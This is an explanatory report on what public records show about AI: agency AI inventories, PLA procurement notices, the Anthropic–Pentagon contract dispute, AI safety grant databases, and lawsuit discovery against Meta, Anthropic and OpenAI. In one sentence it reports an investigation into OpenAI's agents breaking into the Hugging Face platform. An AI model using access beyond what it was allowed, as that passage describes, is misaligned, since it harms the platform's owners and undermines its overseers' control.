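Contract data cover purchases, so they miss tools that agencies' own staff build. Inventories of AI use can include those tools, and federal agencies have had to publish such inventories yearly under a 2020 executive order and a later statute. The 2023 inventory had roughly 700 entries and the 2024 one had 2,133, according to EPIC's *Government Use of AI*. Agencies were certainly using more AI by 2024, but they had also become better at reporting it, and the reporting rules had changed.

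An entry in an agency's AI inventory can include details that a contract record leaves out. For instance, Homeland Security's 2025 inventory named the Japanese company NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-scanning app.

GAO tested an early round of agencies' AI inventories in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty of the 23 agencies it examined reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five of the 20 gave complete information for every entry. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing stage of development, and two agencies listed uses that officials later decided were not AI. In a separate audit of the Department of Homeland Security, GAO reviewed the two cybersecurity entries in the department's inventory, and officials said one of them was not AI.

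Checks like these mostly catch mistakes in the entries that agencies filed and are much less likely to find a system that nobody reported. The rules also exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses, so the inventories leave out the part of government where frontier models have caused the most controversy.

The UK government told departments to publish a record, in a public register, of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in 2025 that the register held only 33 records that January. Departments run far more such tools than that, so the register was then of little use for finding out which ones the government used.

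A stronger test would start with a separate list of known systems and count how many appear in the inventory. The Anthropic dispute provides such a list. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products in February 2026, officials wrote messages about switching them off, many of which ended up in the court record. These messages show that the State Department, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the health department and several others had Claude or were preparing to use it. A researcher could check whether the inventories include these systems. A missing entry would not always be a breach, because agencies may group common office tools together, but that would be a weak explanation for a pattern of missing entries.

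### Chinese military tenders

Outsiders have used procurement notices to study China's military, even though China's government does not answer freedom of information requests from abroad. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its tenders and awards online to attract bidders and limit corruption. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collect the notices, pick out those that concern AI, and trace the companies that won the contracts.

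In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melcher and Murphy found 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records that units of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. The purchases included systems for analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures, recognising targets and steering drones. Only 8% of the 273 suppliers they identified were on US export-control or sanctions lists. This was useful for policy because it showed that the lists missed most of the companies selling AI to the PLA.

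Outsiders seldom get evidence about computing resources, but the same records contain some. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu found 24 contracts that specified AI chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and Xilinx, had designed nearly all of the 97 chips in them. The PLA usually bought from Chinese distributors, and resellers can obscure the original supplier, as they do in American data. But these notices named the chips, so the researchers could still identify the designers.

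CSET's larger study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, covered 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. It found 338 organisations that won at least two AI-related contracts. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won the most, but nearly three quarters of the 338 were firms without declared state ownership, many of them founded after 2010.

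These samples are large but not random. The PLA doesn't publish its most sensitive purchases, so the studies probably overstate routine equipment and understate secret weapons. A notice records an order, but not whether the system worked or ever reached a unit. *Harnessed Lightning* scaled up from the contracts researchers could see to estimate that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The names of suppliers are much firmer evidence than the totals. Chinese officials can also react to such research by publishing less, which makes it hard to compare different years.

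### The terms that came out in the Anthropic dispute

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon revealed more about a frontier developer's government contract than any database had. It began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

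Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept. That afternoon Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created mainly to address foreign sabotage. He also barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The company sued in two courts on 9 March.

When someone challenges a federal agency's decision in court, the agency must file the documents it relied on, known as the administrative record. The record in this case included months of emails in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language. A judge quoted from the emails in a public ruling on 27 August, less than six months after the last one was sent. A FOIA request for them would probably have taken longer, and the agency could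 probably have withheld much of their content under Exemption 4.

The court's account of the facts, most of which neither side disputed, fills in much that USAspending leaves out:

| Subject | What the ruling sets out |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The Pentagon's terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations |
| Forbidden uses | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, at all times |
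| Enforcement | By contract only; Anthropic could not block a forbidden use or see the Pentagon's prompts |
| Control after delivery | Anthropic could not change or shut down a model that the Pentagon had deployed |
| Testing | The Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new model before approving it; Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests |
| Security vetting | Top Secret clearance for the company after an 18-month review |

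The entry on enforcement matters most for judging safety. A developer that bans a dangerous use in its contract has little way of finding out whether a military customer obeys. Anthropic's account of this depends on sworn statements by its own staff, but the government offered no evidence against it and dropped its earlier claim that the company had a back door into deployed models.

In a policy memo on 9 January, Hegseth ordered that any contract through which the department buys AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. Contracts that Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed or renewed since then therefore probably contain it, though their texts are not in the procurement databases. A company could also have negotiated extra limits.

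The court record has large gaps. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but the filings don't include the executive's specific objection. Anthropic's head of policy provided the account of a crucial meeting between Hegseth and Amodei on 24 February, though the government did not contest it. The judge called the government's record "slim" because its only written justification was a four-page memo. Lawsuits produce documents relevant to the dispute, so these filings contain far more about the usage limits than about how the Pentagon used Claude or how much it paid.

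The two courts have so far reached opposite results, under different statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. It also found that Hegseth's designation violated the procurement law he had cited. The judge accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

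In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a designation Hegseth had made under a 2018 supply-chain security law, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was within the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Newsday reported that the dissenter, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

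On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has overturned pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request when he wrote on 20 November. Until it acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands despite Anthropic's win in California.

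## What can grant databases show about AI research?

Governments also pay for AI research through grants, and they usually publish more about a grant than about a contract. Foundations publish lists of their grants voluntarily, and these lists have more gaps. Grant records are useful for finding out who funds the academics and non-profits that study AI from outside the companies. They are much less useful for measuring total spending on AI safety, because the total depends on which grants a researcher counts.

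### What an entry contains

The four most important official databases cover the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most sciences including computing; the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research; UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder; and the EU's research programmes.

| Database | Main contents of an entry | When new awards appear | Trap for anyone adding up entries |
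|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Award Search | Recipient, lead researcher, programme, dates, amount, abstract | Daily updates, at least in 2008 | One search exports at most 3,000 awards |
| NIH RePORTER | Abstract, funding for the year, linked papers, patents and clinical studies | About a week after the budget start date | Each year of support has its own record |
| UKRI Gateway to Research | Abstract, partners, amount committed, later results | Every three months | A project that changes institution appears more than once |
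| CORDIS (EU) | Objective, coordinator, total cost, EU contribution, dates | Monthly data files | The files can differ from the live site |

NSF publishes the abstract of each award but not the proposal, which its *Award Search Overview* describes as the confidential property of the organisation that submitted it. For example, NSF's entry for a small exploratory (EAGER) grant on AI security shows that the National Academy of Sciences received $250,000 to work between September 2025 and August 2026 towards a research agenda for securing AI. Anyone who wanted the detailed plan would have to request the proposal under FOIA, and NSF could withhold parts of it under Exemption 4.

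Grant databases list new awards quickly. NIH's *How RePORT Can Help Applicants and Awardees* (2019) explains that a new grant appears once its budget period has started, and NIH still updates the database weekly. Even UKRI, which updates its database quarterly, publishes far faster than NIST answers a complex FOIA request.

Grants are harder to count than to find because one grant can have a separate record for each year. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), a study of how early funders backed new fields, used 1,202,797 yearly NIH records from 2010 to 2025. Counting by project gave only 244,160 for the same period. Some of the gap comes from projects that began before 2010, but treating each record as a new grant would still overcount several times over.

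Grant amounts can also be misread. UKRI's *A guide to Gateway to Research* defines "funded value" as the sum committed at approval, not the money spent. For grants to companies, the site also lists the total project cost, part of which the company pays. In one of the guide's examples, the project costs £222,196 and the grant covers £155,538, so using the project cost would overstate public funding by 43%. UKRI also leaves out 3.6% of projects and replaces some missing or sensitive abstracts with standard text that a keyword search for AI won't match.

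None of these databases includes rejected applications. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) relied on two large universities for its rejected NSF and NIH proposals. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a funder gave little to AI safety because it preferred other work or because few people applied.

### What foundations choose to publish

Foundations decide what to disclose about their grants. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry lists two grants for international dialogues on AI safety, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, and describes the purpose of each in a sentence or less. The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also describe each grant in one sentence. In the UK, 349 funders, including government bodies and lottery distributors, publish their grants in a common format maintained by the charity 360Giving.

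Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, but its list of grants is incomplete. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, compiled by the small grant-making platform Manifund, reports $324 million for 2025 in the foundation's fund for advanced AI and another $85 million in a broader fund for catastrophic risks. The foundation's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2025 total of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The categories differ, so all three figures could be right.

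Categories can't explain the gap in 2026. Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million in August alone, but according to Manifund's digest of 1 November, the public lists of both funds totalled $287 million for the year so far. The database lacked a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for the safety lab Redwood Research.

Old entries change too. The broader fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants. Anyone quoting such a total should give the date they downloaded the data.

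Other funders publish less. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but it had not published a list by November. Manifund tries to fill such gaps with its Trace database, which combines funders' lists with tax filings and estimates. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject tags and that some totals are guesses. For one multi-donor fund, itemised grants account for only 9% of the estimated $47 million total.

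### Which grants are about AI?

NIH RePORTER has no standard label for projects that use AI, and UKRI advises against using its subject classifications to compare funders, so researchers have to sort the grants themselves.

In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) searched 40,514 notices in which US agencies outside defence and intelligence had invited grant applications between 2009 and 2024. They looked for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found 633 notices. After reading these, they kept 407, so more than a third of the hits were irrelevant. Some of the irrelevant notices contained a term only in a standard appendix.

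Keyword searches can also miss relevant grants. Bateyko and Levy compared the notices with official summaries and spending records, and found agencies promoting AI in grants whose shorter records did not mention it. A keyword search of USAspending alone would have missed those grants.

CSET's *Spurring Science*, an earlier count of federal AI grants, relied on a commercial database's own subject categories. The category it used groups AI with image processing, so the count may include projects that involve no AI.

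Language models now make it cheaper to read every abstract. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal year 2025. They told the model to count a project only if AI played a substantive part, rather than ordinary statistics or computing. It counted 9,363 projects, or 15.9%.

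This method handles varied wording better, but small error rates matter at that scale. If the model wrongly accepted 2% of the projects that don't use AI, it would add about 1,000 to the count, more than a tenth of the total. Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that AI projects received 13.4% more money on average. A large project with many parts is more likely to use AI in at least one of them, so this difference doesn't show that NIH favours AI.

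### Two totals for AI safety

Deciding what counts as AI *safety* is even harder than deciding what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* is the best detailed attempt to do this for public grants. It covers awards by NSF's computing directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The data are old, but the study explains its method in full.

The analysts ran a deliberately broad search for terms such as "AI", "machine learning" and "computer vision", which returned about 1,000 awards a year, many of them not about AI. They read the titles and abstracts of 100 randomly chosen awards from each year and sorted the 500 by hand. Four of the categories made up "trustworthy AI": robustness and safety, interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs), fairness, and privacy. The remaining categories were general capabilities, applications of AI, and "other" for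 awards unrelated to AI.

At the time, NSF was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research. Applying the study's percentages to that sum gives very different answers:

| What counts as safety or trustworthiness | Share of AI funding | Rough yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Only programmes dedicated to it | 2.5% | $20 million |
| Awards mainly about robustness or safety | 6% | $48 million |
| Awards mainly about any of the four topics | 10–15% | $80–120 million |
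| Awards at least partly about one of them | 18% | $144 million |

The last three amounts are approximate, because the percentages come from one directorate and the $800 million covers all of NSF. The yearly samples are also small. A 6% share of 100 awards is about six awards, so two or three extra awards by chance in one year would look like a large shift in priorities. The small samples may be why the analysts found no trend in safety funding.

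Searching for the word "safety", as many people would do first, can give the wrong count of awards for AI safety research. In an invented example, a funder has made 1,000 AI awards, and the word appears in 60 of them. A researcher reads those 60 and finds that 40 study the safety of AI itself, while 20 use AI to make something else safer, such as road traffic. She then reads a random 200 of the other 940 awards and finds that 12 (6%) also study AI safety, which implies about 56 among the 940. Her estimated total is about 96 awards, compared with 60 from the keyword search.

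The 20 irrelevant hits show one kind of error, the loose use of a label. Applicants have reason to stretch a label when a funder has made it a priority. Even careful sorting can't settle how broadly to define AI safety. For example, the federation's robustness category includes work on image classifiers that fail on unfamiliar pictures, which some people who worry about frontier models wouldn't call AI safety.

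The 56 missed awards reflect the opposite error, in which relevant work lacks the label. The federation gives the example of a project on training data that helps a vision model learn reliably useful patterns. The project belongs in the safety category, but its abstract might never use the word "safety". NSF's award to the National Academy of Sciences has "Securing Artificial Intelligence" in its title, which an exact search for "AI safety" would not match.

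Sorting organisations by cause is easier than sorting individual projects, since most organisations describe their mission on a website. The post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts 89 organisations backed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, and attributes about 86% of roughly $34 million to AI. It assigns each grant entirely to the organisation's one or two main causes, regardless of the project funded.

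### Who pays the independent evaluators?

Grant records are better for tracing links between funders and researchers, because a name is easier to check than a category. For example, Redwood Research's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and a reader of that investigation might reasonably ask who funds Redwood. Coefficient Giving disclosed a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood in a blog post, along with a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI. Someone who checked only the foundation's database in November would have missed the Redwood grant.

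Developers partly fund some independent research through an intermediary. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the safety research group FAR.AI lists Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund among its supporters. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, backs the AI Safety Fund and has managed it directly since 2025, when the non-profit that used to administer it announced its closure. Readers of FAR.AI's work would want to know about this link, though it is not evidence that the group's findings favour developers.

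Pooled funds make each funder's share harder to see. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year through the fund, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). The backers don't publish how much each gave, so outsiders can't work out how much of a professor's grant came from a company whose models the professor studies.

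Grant databases don't list developers' payments to evaluators, because these are made under private contracts. Developers often commission and pay evaluators themselves. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe this as a source of conflicts of interest. Grant databases also tend to miss free computing. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia, a major supplier to AI developers, promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents.

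Grant databases also don't record researchers' personal ties to technology companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 study which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the developers, and that one evaluation standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Outsiders can use grant records to check part of such a disclosure, but not shareholdings.

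Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies and also funds AI policy work, which creates a conflict of interest. In October 2026 it explained that it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. A large gift to a malaria charity may therefore consist of shares in an AI company, and a search for AI grants would not find it.

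End dates are also worth recording because they show when an evaluator's money may run out. All twelve African evaluation projects examined in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) depended on time-limited resources, such as research grants and credits from technology providers. Such a group may test one version of a model well but have no money left to test an updated version.

### Changed priorities and cancelled awards

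Funding notices are often the earliest sign of a change in priorities, because agencies publish them months before any award. In autumn 2026, for instance, NSF and the defence research agency DARPA invited US universities to apply for grants of about $1.5 million to study how to interpret and control AI systems.

Grant notices also show what funders neglect. Bateyko and Levy found AI-specific judging criteria or conditions in only nine grant programmes. They describe US housing officials who bought security cameras with federal anti-crime grants and then used facial recognition to track tenants. The grant terms had not forbidden this, and the housing department banned automated surveillance in later grants.

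Award counts need more caution because a temporary delay can look like a policy change. NIH made noticeably fewer awards in October and November 2025 than in earlier years, but the numbers later recovered. NIH (2026) attributes the dip to a lapse in government funding that delayed awards.

Cancellations are harder to spot because NIH RePORTER always shows the latest version of an entry, so a cancelled award may look like an ordinary one with an earlier end date. When the Trump administration terminated thousands of NIH and NSF grants in 2025, volunteers built trackers to follow them. Researchers can look for cancelled AI safety projects by regularly saving copies of the data and comparing them. NIH also keeps frozen yearly figures for each institution, which help to check totals.

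### The money behind frontier models

The main limit of grant data is that private investors and companies pay for frontier models. Microsoft alone has committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, enough to fund NSF's AI research for about 16 years at $800 million a year. Federal grants paid for much of the early academic work on machine learning, but grant databases don't cover models that developers train with their own money.

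Grant databases describe research related to AI models. An entry may show that a university team plans to test a commercial chatbot for dangerous advice, who is paying for the work and when it should end. It won't give the chatbot's training data, computing budget or internal test results.

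## What do lawsuits bring into the open about AI companies?

A judge can order an AI developer to hand over its training data, source code and private emails, and judges have done so several times since 2024. But most of the material went only to the opposing lawyers and their experts, and the public saw little beyond what those lawyers used in court.

### How an internal document becomes public

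Meta employees' messages about pirated books went through nearly every step of this process. In July 2023 the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and a third writer sued Meta in federal court in San Francisco for training its Llama models on their books.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs give their version of events and name the laws they think the defendant broke. Anyone can read it through PACER, the federal courts' online records system, for ten cents a page. Kadrey and the others had no internal documents at this stage, so they relied on Meta's research paper, which listed a collection called Books3 among Llama's training data.

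The defendant then usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge finds that the allegations, even if true, would not amount to a legal wrong, the case ends and the plaintiff may see few of the company's files. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI's lawsuit ended this way because the judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

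A case that isn't dismissed moves on to discovery, where each side can request evidence from the other. A judge can refuse requests that would be disproportionately burdensome. Lawyers also question witnesses under oath in recorded interviews called depositions.

Most discovery never reaches the docket, because lawyers in a big case may exchange hundreds of thousands of documents and attach only a few hundred to their filings. Federal rules bar the parties from filing discovery material with the court until they use it in the case. Companies also rarely hand over sensitive papers without a protective order, which typically lets them mark a document confidential, or restrict it to the other side's outside lawyers and experts so that even the plaintiffs can't read it. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a judge may forbid a newspaper to publish what it learned only through discovery.

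In late 2024 the authors suing Meta asked to add new claims, citing the internal messages as support. Meta asked the judge to seal those passages. Federal courts in the western states, where most US frontier developers have their headquarters, require "compelling reasons" to seal documents that bear on the merits of a case, but only "good cause" to seal those attached to a procedural dispute. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected most of Meta's request, writing that it was "designed to avoid negative publicity". The public could then read the messages, 18 months after the authors sued.

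If Chhabria had agreed with Meta, the docket would have contained a redacted document, or only an entry noting that one was filed.

A trial can make more of the case file public, but only about one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches trial. *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) limited lawyers to exhibits they had already listed, and jurors could see an exhibit only after the judge admitted it or both sides agreed.

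A lawyer's mistake can also make documents public. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that Musk's lawyers failed to object to one document during his cross-examination on 30 April. This allowed wide-ranging evidence about his $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI. The court released the offer letter the next day.

Witnesses testify in open court, but people elsewhere may struggle to check what they said. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), the court began streaming live audio of the trial on 4 May, the week after Musk's cross-examination, and prohibited recording. Official transcripts normally go on PACER 90 days after the court reporter files them. Until then, most outsiders depend on journalists' notes.

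### How much weight each kind of record can bear

Journalists often report that something "emerged in court" without explaining how. It could be a lawyer's accusation or a judge's conclusion, which deserve very different amounts of trust.

| Kind of record | Who vouches for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | A lawyer, who needs a reasonable basis for it but doesn't swear to it | Four nonprofits allege that developers have no realistic plan to prevent harm |
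| Sworn statement | A witness, who risks prosecution for lying | A former OpenAI executive testified that its chief executive had misled her about a safety review |
| Exhibit | The judge or both sides accept that the jury may consider the document | A 2018 email to Musk about a rival lab |
| Agreed fact | Both sides | A list of dates and donations in *Musk v. Altman* |
| Finding | A judge or jury, after weighing the evidence | Musk sued too late |

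In the 2018 email, the sender repeats a rumour about the rival lab's staff that she had heard from two people. The email's release as an exhibit is good evidence that she wrote it, but almost no evidence that the rumour was true.

Sworn statements can also contain unintentional mistakes. In a 2025 dispute between music publishers and Anthropic, an Anthropic data scientist filed a sworn declaration that gave the wrong title and authors for an article it cited. The publishers' lawyers checked the reference, and Anthropic's lawyers explained that they had used Claude to format the citation. The judge struck out the paragraph that relied on it.

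Campaigners sometimes treat the allegations in a lawsuit as evidence. After Musk sued OpenAI, Public Citizen urged California's attorney general to investigate the company and titled its announcement *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. One claim it highlighted was that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. That was true and easy to check, because OpenAI had announced in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it would withhold such details. Musk's complaint only pointed to the evidence in that report.

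### What only the lawyers could see

The public has learned the least from the largest disclosures. On 27 January 2025 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give lawyers for a group of authors all of "English Colang", a dataset it had used to train GPT-4. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Debevoise, describes the dispute.

OpenAI had already handed over two datasets that allegedly contained pirated copies of the authors' books. For English Colang, it offered only documents of 20,000 words or more, reasoning that books are long. The authors replied that this would miss some copies. OpenAI argued that handing over everything would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system.

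The judge ordered full production of the dataset but sealed its size and technical specifications, along with the security rules for protecting it. The public knows the dataset's name and that OpenAI used it for GPT-4, but not how big it is.

Lawyers borrowed the rules for inspecting training data from disputes over software. In the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge allowed experts to examine ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection. OpenAI agreed to similar rules for an earlier round of training data in a lawsuit brought by authors. Reviewers had to show identification, sign a log and leave their phones outside.

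Training data is harder to inspect than code because there is so much more of it. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, defendants can argue that a request is disproportionate because of the data's size, and most inspection agreements provide for technical guidance because data formats vary widely. Both sides often prefer a shortcut, such as searching the data for particular titles. In the lawsuit against Meta, the judge granted access to data used in fine-tuning Llama (extra training that adjusts a finished model) but refused access to the raw data because of its size.

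Inspection can also go wrong. In November 2024, lawyers for the *Times* and other newspapers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased search results from one of the machines provided for the review. The lawyers and their experts had already spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI disputed their account.

In the newspapers' case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI said that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and it wanted to search for the relevant ones itself. On 2 December 2025 Wang refused to reconsider, saying that even conversations without copied articles bore on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

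She relied on three protections for users' privacy: the 20 million conversations were a tiny part of the tens of billions OpenAI had kept, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order was in place. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

| Material | Who could examine it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| "English Colang" training data | The authors' lawyers, under sealed security rules | Its name and its use in GPT-4 |
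| ChatGPT source code | The newspapers' lawyers and experts, in a secure room | That the review would take place |
| 20 million ChatGPT conversations | Lawyers and experts for the newspapers and other plaintiffs | The size of the sample and the dates it covered |

A random sample of 20 million conversations would be very valuable to a safety researcher, who could see, for instance, how often people ask a chatbot about suicide or weapons and how it answers. But the plaintiffs' experts are looking for copied text. The protective order lets them use the sample only for the lawsuit, so they could not simply publish anything alarming they noticed about safety.

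### What the copyright cases made public

Copyright lawsuits have told outsiders more about training data than the developers ever chose to publish. The most detailed account concerns Anthropic.

Three authors sued the company in 2024 in a case called *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In Lieff Cabraser's *First Amended Complaint*, named here after one of the law firms that represented them, they alleged that Anthropic had "intentionally downloaded known pirated copies of books from the internet". On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup set out what discovery had established:

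- Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, which contained 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021.
- That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site.
- In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from a site called Pirate Library Mirror.
- Anthropic later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.
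- It kept the pirated copies even after deciding not to use some of them for training.

Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. His ruling also describes filters Anthropic placed between Claude and its users to stop the model from reproducing the authors' text. Contract and grant records would be very unlikely to contain this kind of detail about a deployed system.

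The second case against Anthropic, *Concord v. Anthropic*, has revealed less. Concord and other music publishers sued in October 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In an agreement filed with the court in January 2025, Anthropic confirmed that it had guardrails against this and would keep them in place. The two sides also argued over how many of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over as a sample, and the faulty citation came from that dispute.

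Other plaintiffs can read a public ruling even when a case has a protective order. After Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* described the downloads, the publishers in *Concord* tried to add piracy claims to their own case. The *Concord* judge refused because it was too late, so they filed a new lawsuit in January 2026.

The *Kadrey* messages are more candid than anything in Alsup's ruling, because Meta's employees wrote them for one another. They discussed using Library Genesis, described in one document as "a dataset we know to be pirated", and recorded that the team had approval after "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Another employee remarked that downloading such files on a company laptop didn't feel right. Someone also warned that press coverage could weaken Meta's negotiating position with regulators. Government records might eventually show what Meta told regulators, but they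 would not show these internal concerns.

Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's decision. He wrote that the authors had made the wrong arguments and that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. He also reported that experts who used prompts designed to extract the authors' books from Llama could not get more than about 50 words from any one book. This is a rare public example of testing on a large AI model in which each side's experts could scrutinise the other's methods.

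These disclosures were all relevant to whether the companies had copied books. None of the rulings deals with whether Claude or Llama could help someone build a weapon, or whether either model behaves differently when tested, because neither question was relevant to copyright.

### What Musk v. Altman revealed about safety decisions

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came closer to the subject of safety. Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, claiming that its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and others had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. That mission was to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, so Musk's lawyers could use poor safety practices as evidence that OpenAI had abandoned it.

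Most of the early exhibits were old. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes about 80 exhibits released by 1 May. Roughly three quarters date from 2018 or earlier. Only six carry a date after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and they consist of Musk's social media posts, text messages about the dispute and his offer letter. None records a safety test. (The list stops before the testimony about OpenAI's 2023 boardroom crisis, so later exhibits may be more recent.)

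A few of the old emails concern safety. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In October he proposed a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that could compromise humanity's safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk replied, "Yup." These emails are good evidence of the founders' intentions, but they predate every ChatGPT model by years.

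The testimony was more recent, and some of it contrasts sharply with the emails:

| Witness | Role at OpenAI | Testimony | Age of the events at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Altman wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board | About 2½ years |
| Natasha McCauley | Director until November 2023 | The board had "real doubts" that it could trust what Altman said | About 2½ years and more |
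| Shivon Zilis | Former director | The board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT's release had involved no communication with it | About 3½ years |
| Rosie Campbell | Safety employee | OpenAI became more focused on products and dissolved her team | 1½ years and more |

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes the most specific evidence, a video deposition in which Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to bypass the board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". When the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said only that he was "not consistently candid" with them. Murati's sworn testimony gave the public a concrete example.

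Her testimony concerns what Altman told her, and it doesn't establish that the model went to users without a review. Musk's lawyer later asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which reported the exchange, notes that Schizer's job was to give an opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove. His answer is therefore not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

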